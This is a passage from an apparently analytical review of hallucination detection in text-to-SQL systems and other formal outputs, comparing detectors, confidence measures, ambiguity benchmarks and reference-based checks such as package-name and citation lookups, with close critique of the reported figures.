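| Detector | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: F1 | CodeLlama: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
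| MRSQLGen | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| The same model as judge | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

They attribute SelfCheckGPT's low recall to the fact that a model asked the same question several times tends to write nearly the same SQL, so a wrong query looks consistent. That is plausible, but their version of SelfCheckGPT was also at a disadvantage because it measured how many short token sequences the queries shared. Two queries that differ only in `>` and `<` look almost identical by this measure, although they return different rows. Comparing the queries' results works better, as the tests of confidence below show.

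MRSQLGen is slow, taking 73 seconds per BIRD question with GPT-4o, compared with 62 seconds when GPT-4o was used as a judge. The failures sampled had two main causes. MRSQLGen sometimes picked rewriting rules that did not fit the mistake, and the model that rewrote the questions sometimes introduced new mistakes.

### How good is an F1 score of 0.944?

MRSQLGen's best F1 score, 0.944 for CodeLlama on BIRD, means little without knowing how often CodeLlama was wrong. If a share $p$ of the queries is wrong, flagging every query has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, and therefore

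$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The paper does not give $p$, but the GPT-5.1 judge's results put an upper bound on it. The judge flagged 79.1% of the wrong queries, and 35.1% of the queries it flagged were wrong. For every 100 wrong queries, it therefore flagged about 79 of them and 146 correct ones. This means there were at least 146 correct queries for every 100 wrong ones, so $p$ is at most 41% and flagging every query would score at most 0.58.

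That limit assumes that both detectors saw the same queries. An error rate of 41% is also suspiciously low for CodeLlama, because GPT-4 got more than half of BIRD wrong in Qu and colleagues' tests. But MRSQLGen's score does not depend on the limit, since flagging every query would reach 0.944 only if 89% of them were wrong.

The errors in BIRD's references are a more serious problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues counted a query as hallucinated if its result differed from the reference's. When Jin and colleagues corrected their 100 BIRD questions, an average of 16 of each system's answers went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. If 50 of 100 queries fail against the old references and the corrections have this average effect, 42 queries are really wrong, but only 34 of those are labelled as hallucinated. A perfect detector would flag all 42 and score an F1 of 0.74 against the old labels.

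This estimate is rough because some of the corrections changed the question as well as the reference, and because Lin, Zhu and colleagues drew on 10,962 BIRD questions, most of which Jin and colleagues did not examine. Still, a detector that never sees the references should have trouble predicting the annotators' mistakes, so a score of 0.944 is hard to explain unless the references in the larger set are much better than those Jin and colleagues examined. The 0.69 for GPT-4o is easier to believe.

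### The model's own confidence

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compares several ways to estimate how likely a query is to be right. The simplest is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another is to have the model write several queries, run them all and take the share that return the same result. The rest use token probabilities.

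SQL-Aware Confidence leaves out tokens that don't affect the result, such as extra brackets or the optional word `INNER`. It also adds up the probabilities of interchangeable spellings. If a model gives 50% to `select` and 45% to `SELECT`, the combined probability is 95%, because the two differ only in capitalization.

The remaining probabilities can be multiplied or averaged. For a query of 40 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the product is 0.45 and the average is 0.98. Multiplying penalises long queries, while averaging can hide a single low-probability token. If 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a column name has 0.3, the average is still 0.97.

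With GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC (the chance that a right query gets a higher confidence than a wrong one) was:

| Source of the confidence | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all tokens, multiplied | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| SQL-Aware Confidence, multiplied | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SQL-Aware Confidence, averaged | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Share of sampled queries with the same result | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| A number stated by the model | 0.56 | 0.58 |
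| The same, with reasoning and the query's result | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Averaging did better on BIRD, where most queries are long, and multiplying did better on Spider, where they are shorter. The model's stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing. On BIRD, it differed from the actual share of correct queries by 52 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for the averaged version of SQL-Aware Confidence. The scores for sampled queries show that repeated answers contain useful information if one compares their results.

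It is less clear which errors low confidence reveals. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, found that the entropy of the model's probabilities was better at exposing irrelevant questions than wrong queries for sensible ones. By contrast, Bacciu and colleagues' simple threshold helped with ordinary errors, but on ontology gaps and unrelated commands it did slightly worse than never raising an alarm. The choice of threshold probably explains part of the conflict, since the trained detector got useful information about gaps from the same confidence score.

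### Reading the query against the question

A model can also judge a query by reading it alongside the question and the schema. To test this, Liu, Shen and colleagues assembled 2,018 queries generated by three text-to-SQL systems, 1,019 correct and 999 wrong. They drew the questions from BIRD after removing those with faulty references.

Six models judged the queries, with an average accuracy of 75.16%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the highest, at 76.81%, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but flagged 31% of the correct ones. Gemini caught 67% of the wrong queries and flagged 14% of the correct ones.

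The even split between right and wrong queries makes these judges look more useful than they would be with a good parser, which writes fewer wrong queries. If only 200 of 1,000 queries were wrong, GPT-4o would catch 171 of them but wrongly flag 252 correct ones, so 60% of its flags would be false alarms.

The benchmark's labels also do not match its definition of an error. Liu, Shen and colleagues count a query as wrong if it gives the right result only for the current contents of the database. However, they assigned the labels by comparing results on one database, so a query that was right by luck is labelled "correct", and a judge that recognised the error would be marked wrong.

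The judges were much worse at saying what was wrong. They correctly named a wrong sort direction in 58% to 83% of cases, but a `DISTINCT` error in at most 7%. None of the six identified a wrong type of join, such as one that leaves students who have taken no course out of a list of all students. A judge may still have flagged some of these queries for the wrong reason, which is enough to warn a user but could mislead a model that has to repair the query. A repair study, *Why, Where, How* (2026), avoids this problem by giving its method the error types that the human annotators recorded, so its results show how well a model can fix a query after a correct diagnosis.

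Other systems combine a model's judgement with outside evidence. *SQLens* (2025) uses signals from the database and the model to find the faulty clause. No single signal is reliable, so SQLens combines them by *weak supervision*, which estimates how much to trust each one without a large set of labelled examples. Its F1 score was 25.78% higher than the best method in which a model judged its own queries. It is too slow for live use, and the model sometimes failed to fix a query even after a correct diagnosis.

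*ErrorLLM* (2026) first applies fixed rules to the structure of the query, then uses a trained model to detect errors of meaning that the rules cannot catch. The model is given the rules' results, and the final list includes every error found by either. This catches more errors than either would alone, but the model cannot remove a false alarm raised by the rules.

The agent that Jin and colleagues built goes further by writing its own queries to test a suspicion. For instance, it can look at the values in a column to check whether they distinguish schools from school districts. Experts confirmed errors in 228 (83%) of the 274 BIRD references it flagged. Flagging every reference would have been right 53% of the time. The agent also found 138 of the 161 errors in the earlier human audit. It needed about five steps and 44 cents per question, which is affordable for checking a benchmark but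 expensive for a busy company database. The queries it checked came from human annotators, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to find than a model's.

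## Does formal structure make detection more precise?

Looking up a column name gives a definite answer, while most checks on text give an estimate. This suggests that software can detect hallucination more precisely in queries than in text, where "precisely" means with an exact verdict instead of a probable one. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The symbols that a query may use form a finite list.
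2. Every query has one fixed meaning.
3. Software can run a query and compare its result with another.
4. Each question has one correct meaning for the query to match.

The finite list is enough to detect an invented symbol, but detecting a query that runs and answers a different question from the one asked requires the other three premises. The premise about questions is the weakest of the three.

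### Names on a list

A schema lists every table and column, so the valid names for these in SQL do form a finite list. Checking a query against that list catches only invented symbols, which made up less than 3% of the errors that Shen and colleagues counted. The check depends on having the list rather than on SQL's grammar, so it can also be applied to ordinary text where names should come from a list.

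When a chatbot helps with programming, it often recommends *packages*, bundles of ready-made code that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. PyPI either has a package with a given name or doesn't, even if the name appears in the middle of an English sentence.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The rate for commercial models has hardly changed, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, was at 4.8%.

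The lookup in earlier versions of the study produced false positives because it used an outdated list of packages and counted many import names as inventions. In Python, the name used to install a package can differ from the name used in code. For example, developers install `scikit-image` but write `import skimage`. When Churilov checked the names against the live registries, a fifth of the alleged hallucinations were removed, mostly because they were correct import names.

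A package name on the list can still be the wrong one. Attackers can register a name that models tend to invent, fill the package with malware and wait for developers to install it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware, and a lookup would now find all 25. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of these did not exist, and the other half were flagged because a classifier rated their registry entries as suspicious. That rating is again an estimate.

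Software can look up citations too, but no complete list of publications exists, so a real work can be missing from the databases that such checks use. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study of 13 models that invented between 14% and 95% of their references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 published biomedical papers.

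False alarms can therefore far outnumber actual fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI surveys were fabricated. Correcting how the references were extracted and classified lowered the figure to about 0.14%.

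A model can still make many errors when it is restricted to a complete list. In *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a model answered questions by picking nodes from an extract of a knowledge graph. The software blocked any node outside the extract, though the model could reply "unknown". Excluding those replies, 49% to 72% of the nodes it picked were wrong, depending on the test set. Some errors were hard to avoid because the extract did not always contain the right answer.

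Sawczyn and colleagues had to train a detector to find the hallucinated nodes, and it reached F1 scores between 82 and 87. If these scores treat hallucinated nodes as the positive class, flagging every node would have scored over 83 on two of the three test sets.

### A formal notation without a database

*Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR) is a graph notation for the meaning of a sentence. In simplified form, the graph for "The teacher told the student to leave" is:

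```
(t / tell-01
   :ARG0 (a / teacher)
   :ARG2 (s / student)
   :ARG1 (l / leave-11
      :ARG0 s))
```

The letters are labels for the things in the sentence. `ARG0` marks the person who does something, here the teacher. `ARG2` marks the person told, and `ARG1` marks what the teacher told them. In the last line, the student is the one who leaves.

If a parser wrote `a` instead of `s` in the last line, the graph would represent the teacher as the one leaving. The graph would still be well formed, and there is no database of teachers and students to run it on. Only a comparison with the sentence, or with a graph drawn by a human expert, would reveal the mistake.

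The usual score, Smatch, measures how many concepts and links two graphs share. The wrong graph has the same four concepts as the right one and three of its four links, so it matches on seven of eight items, or 0.875. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) gives 0.83 as the level of agreement between human annotators and shows a parser that had reached this level confusing a teacher with a student in this way.

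Their repair system turns the parser's graph back into a sentence and has a language model compare that sentence with the original. A separate program checks the graph's format, but it can't detect that a graph has the wrong person leaving. The system changed 31% of the graphs for a set of difficult sentences and brought them closer to the experts' graphs overall. But it finds errors of meaning by comparing two English sentences, so that check is still an estimate.

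### What a fixed meaning settles

A SQL query has one meaning on a given database system, which is an advantage over English. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents a program that describes queries exactly in words, including how they treat ties and missing values. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, produced the right result for 96% to 100% of BIRD questions when given such descriptions of the reference queries, compared with 49% to 74% when given the original wording.

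The models could evidently write the SQL when given an exact description of what it should do. But the descriptions also specified which columns to use and the order of the calculations, so the gap does not measure ambiguity alone.

A fixed meaning does not show whether the user intended that meaning. One of their examples is a request for the average rental price per day of some films. Two formulas are possible:

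```
AVG(price / days)
AVG(price) / AVG(days)
```

Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The first formula averages the daily prices, $3 and $1, which gives $2.00. The second divides the average price of $6 by the average of four days, which gives $1.50. Both formulas have an exact meaning and use real columns, but neither query shows which average the user wanted. All four models used the first formula. Two mentioned that there was a choice, but only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also supplied the second formula.

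Mathematicians have the same problem with Lean, a language in which a computer checks statements and proofs. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. One system produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two judge models both rated the translation faithful for only 57.7%. The judges rejected some faithful translations, so the true gap is probably a little smaller.

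Proving a formal statement does not show that it is a faithful translation either. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false, so a failed attempt to prove it might reveal the mistake. Another faulty translation is still provable, so a successful proof does not distinguish it from the faithful one.

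### What running a query adds

Running generated queries exposes those that the database engine rejects. It also allows queries to be compared by their results, since two queries that return different results on the same database cannot mean the same thing. Two paragraphs of text cannot be compared this way. But unless the second query is a reliable reference, a difference shows only that at least one of the two is wrong.

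Without a second query, the result may be just a plausible number. Sullutrone and colleagues tested questions that depended on knowledge the model did not have, such as what counts as a "gold badge". When models answered with SQL anyway, 64% of the queries used a number that appeared in neither the question nor the supplied information. One query, for example, treated a gold badge as a reputation of at least 1,000. An invented number like this is about the closest SQL equivalent to a made-up crime rate, and the query runs without any sign of a problem.

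### Questions with several correct queries, or none

The remaining premise is that each question has one correct meaning. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) is a program that generates questions for which this is false. It covers three types of ambiguous question and three types of unanswerable question:

| Type | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous column | "List the field goals percentages of each player" | Two columns fit |
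| Ambiguous scope | "List the player that every team supports" | One player for all teams, or one for each |
| Ambiguous attachment | "List hotels and pods priced at 200" | The price may apply only to the pods |
| Missing column | "What is the number of Fouls for LeBron James?" | The table does not record fouls |
| Undefined calculation | "What is the efficiency score of LeBron James?" | Nobody has supplied a formula |
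| Outside SQL | A request for the final score of a future game | Standard SQL cannot forecast |

To make an ambiguous question about airlines' baggage rules, SQUAB proceeds as follows:

1. It finds columns whose names have similar meanings, here `BagWeight` and `BagPieces`.
2. A language model suggests a term that covers both, "baggage limit".
3. Software writes a query for each airline's maximum `BagWeight`, then makes a second one by swapping in `BagPieces`.
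4. The language model writes a question that fits both queries: "What is the maximum baggage limit for each airline?"

SQUAB makes good use of SQL's fixed meanings because it has both interpretations before it has the question. For an unanswerable question, a model makes up a plausible column, such as `LiquidsLimit`, and software confirms that a query using it fails. The failure proves only that the column does not exist. If the made-up column were `age` and the table had dates of birth, the query would fail even though the table could answer the question.

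Papicchio and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and told them how to mark a question as unanswerable. The two commercial models recognised these shares of the unanswerable questions:

| Type | GPT-4o-mini, public tables | GPT-4o-mini, company tables | Gemini 1.5 Pro, public tables | Gemini 1.5 Pro, company tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column | 66% | 41% | 55% | 28% |
| Undefined calculation | 43% | 45% | 29% | 24% |
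| Outside SQL | 91% | 78% | 90% | 71% |

Missing columns, the type most like France's crime rate, were much harder to recognise than requests for a forecast. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two open models, recognised no unanswerable questions. All four models had difficulty with ambiguous questions. None scored above 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had to return every correct query for a question about the company tables.

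Newer models still tend to choose one meaning of an ambiguous question. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on four kinds of ambiguity, and on average the models recognised between 13% and 38% of the cases. Xu, Lin and Ma found that models could usually compute each of two interpretations when asked for it explicitly. In those cases, when the question left the interpretation open, the models returned both answers between 15% of the time (GPT-6 Luna) and 58% of the time (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

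In a benchmark, such questions can make an exact comparison wrong. One BIRD question asks how many banned cards have a white border. The reference query counts 258 database rows, which describe only 89 different cards. All four models answered 89, and BIRD counts that as an error. Xu, Lin and Ma confirmed 79 BIRD questions where a second interpretation was valid and gave a different result. Accepting either interpretation raised the models' accuracy on these questions from 25% to 57%. A detector that treated every mismatch as a hallucination would therefore have raised a false alarm on nearly a third of the answers to them. Annotation errors cause additional false alarms.

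The premise therefore holds for misused symbols and missing conditions only when the question is clear and someone has recorded its meaning correctly. It does not hold for ontology gaps, because there is no correct query to compare with. To detect a gap, a checker must show that no combination of existing symbols would answer the question, and it cannot do that by looking up individual names.

Ambiguity affects chatbots as well, so it gives neither kind of output an advantage. A chatbot can state which meaning it chose, and a text-to-SQL system can do the same if it adds an explanation in English. Xu, Lin and Ma's remedy has a model first decide whether a question is open to several interpretations and then answer each one separately. This raised the share of such questions for which the model answered every interpretation by 29 to 63 percentage points, compared with giving a single answer.

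### Statements about a fully known world

Software can also check claims in text exactly if it has a complete record of the facts. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which counts a false claim about a reference world as a hallucination. It uses simple grid games, chess positions and sessions on a Linux computer as its worlds. A model reads a description of what it can observe and answers questions about it. In the grid games and chess, software computes the correct answers from the state of the game and its rules.

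| World | Questions | GPT-5.5: wrong answers | Claude Opus 4.6: wrong answers | GPT-4o-mini: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid games | 839 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 28.1% |
| Chess | 350 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 62.9% |
| Linux sessions | 529 | 5.9% | 15.7% | 51.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could reason before answering. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of the questions about directly visible things wrong, but 25.3% of the questions about causes and effects, such as which squares a flood would leave passable.

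Because the labels are exact, researchers can change one detail and measure its effect. In one game, an accurate notice board explaining the rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4% to 42.0%. In chess, Liu and colleagues added a line of standard notation with two pieces swapped, so that it contradicted the board, and GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%.

This exactness also depends on the answer format. In the grid games, the models reply with yes or no, a number, a position or a similarly limited answer. If they described the room in a free paragraph, software would first have to split the paragraph into claims, with all the difficulties that involves. The definition is also very broad, since it counts a miscalculated chess move as a hallucination.

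The labels for the Linux sessions are less certain. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of the session and rated how clearly the records established each answer. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with the top rating, but that rating is a model's judgement. GPT-5.5 did worst on the questions meant to test whether a model recognises insufficient evidence, getting 23.1% wrong. Some of those errors may come from faulty labels, because it is much harder to establish that a long log lacks the evidence to answer a question than that a file exists.

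### Turning a text into a database

Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, try to give ordinary text the advantages of a database. Their system, TeQHallu, works in four steps:

1. The model reads the source passages and writes SQL that creates tables and fills them with facts.
2. It reads the response under test and writes `SELECT` queries to retrieve the facts that bear on it.
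3. Software runs the queries.
4. The model compares the results with the response, the passages and its own first impression, then decides whether the response contains a hallucination.

In one example, a response states that the passages do not give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The database returns a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so TeQHallu flags the response.

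With Gemini 2.5 Flash on RAGTruth, the averages over question answering, summaries and texts written from data were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 48.2 | 95.4 | 61.6 |
| Checking claims one at a time | 53.3 | 91.7 | 65.7 |
| Strict matching of database entries | 39.9 | 51.3 | 39.7 |
| TeQHallu | 61.7 | 88.9 | 71.3 |

TeQHallu raised fewer false alarms than asking the model directly, but missed more hallucinations. The strict version, which compared identifiers in the response with those in the database without any judgement, did much worse than asking the model. TeQHallu needs the model's final reading of the text to make the database useful. The gain also depends on the model. With three open models, F1 rose by at most 2.3 points, and with one of them it did not rise.

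Vukovic and colleagues also tested TeQHallu on 210 dialogues, such as conversations about bookings. Its F1 score was 58.1, compared with 53.5 for asking Gemini directly. In this test, TeQHallu built its database from the dialogue it was checking. This can expose a contradiction between two turns, but a false statement that enters the database as a fact will appear well supported.

### Can TeQHallu's own queries be wrong?

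TeQHallu performs text-to-SQL, so its queries can contain any of the errors that other text-to-SQL systems make. Vukovic and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can affect the verdict. They inspected the databases for 150 RAGTruth documents and found that 128 (85.3%) contained all the information in the source. TeQHallu reached the wrong verdict in 8 of the 22 cases with an incomplete database and in 8 of the 128 with a complete one.

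They conclude that most errors come from the model's general reasoning, not from the SQL. Their figures do not really support this. Half of the wrong verdicts involved an incomplete database, although only 15% of the databases were incomplete. The error rate was 36% with an incomplete database and 6% with a complete one. The sample is small, but missing facts seem to make errors much more likely.

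The inspection covered what went into the database, not whether the later `SELECT` queries targeted the right facts. In one example, a response lists whole wheat flour among foods that contain gluten. TeQHallu retrieves every food that the database marks as containing gluten, does not find the flour, and labels it unsupported. This applies the closed-world assumption to a table that a model has just extracted from three short passages. Whole wheat flour does contain gluten, and the passages name wheat as a source of it. A strict faithfulness check might still flag the flour, but its absence from the table is not conclusive, as a column's absence from a schema would be.

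### The form of the output or the reference?

These cases make it possible to separate the form of an output from the reference available for checking it:

| | Complete reference | Incomplete reference or none |
|---|---|---|
| Formal output | A column name, checked against the schema | An AMR graph of a new sentence, or a query for an ambiguous question |
| Text | An answer about a grid game, or a package name | A citation of an obscure work, or most of what a chatbot writes from memory |

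A complete reference makes exact checks possible for text as well as for formal output, so the advantage comes mainly from the reference. Formal notation alone was not enough to check who leaves in an AMR graph. TeQHallu's verdicts also remain estimates, because its reference is a model's interpretation of the source.

The form of the output still matters, because it determines how easily software can check the output against the reference. A program can extract every column name from a query without judging meaning. HalluWorld achieves something similar for text by restricting the answers, but the same restriction would severely limit a chatbot. Queries also don't need a specially built reference, because a database already needs a schema to work.

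A database schema doesn't record what a user meant by "average rental price per day", so a query is little easier than a sentence to check against that meaning. The user can clarify which of the two averages they meant, but only if the system tells them that there are two.
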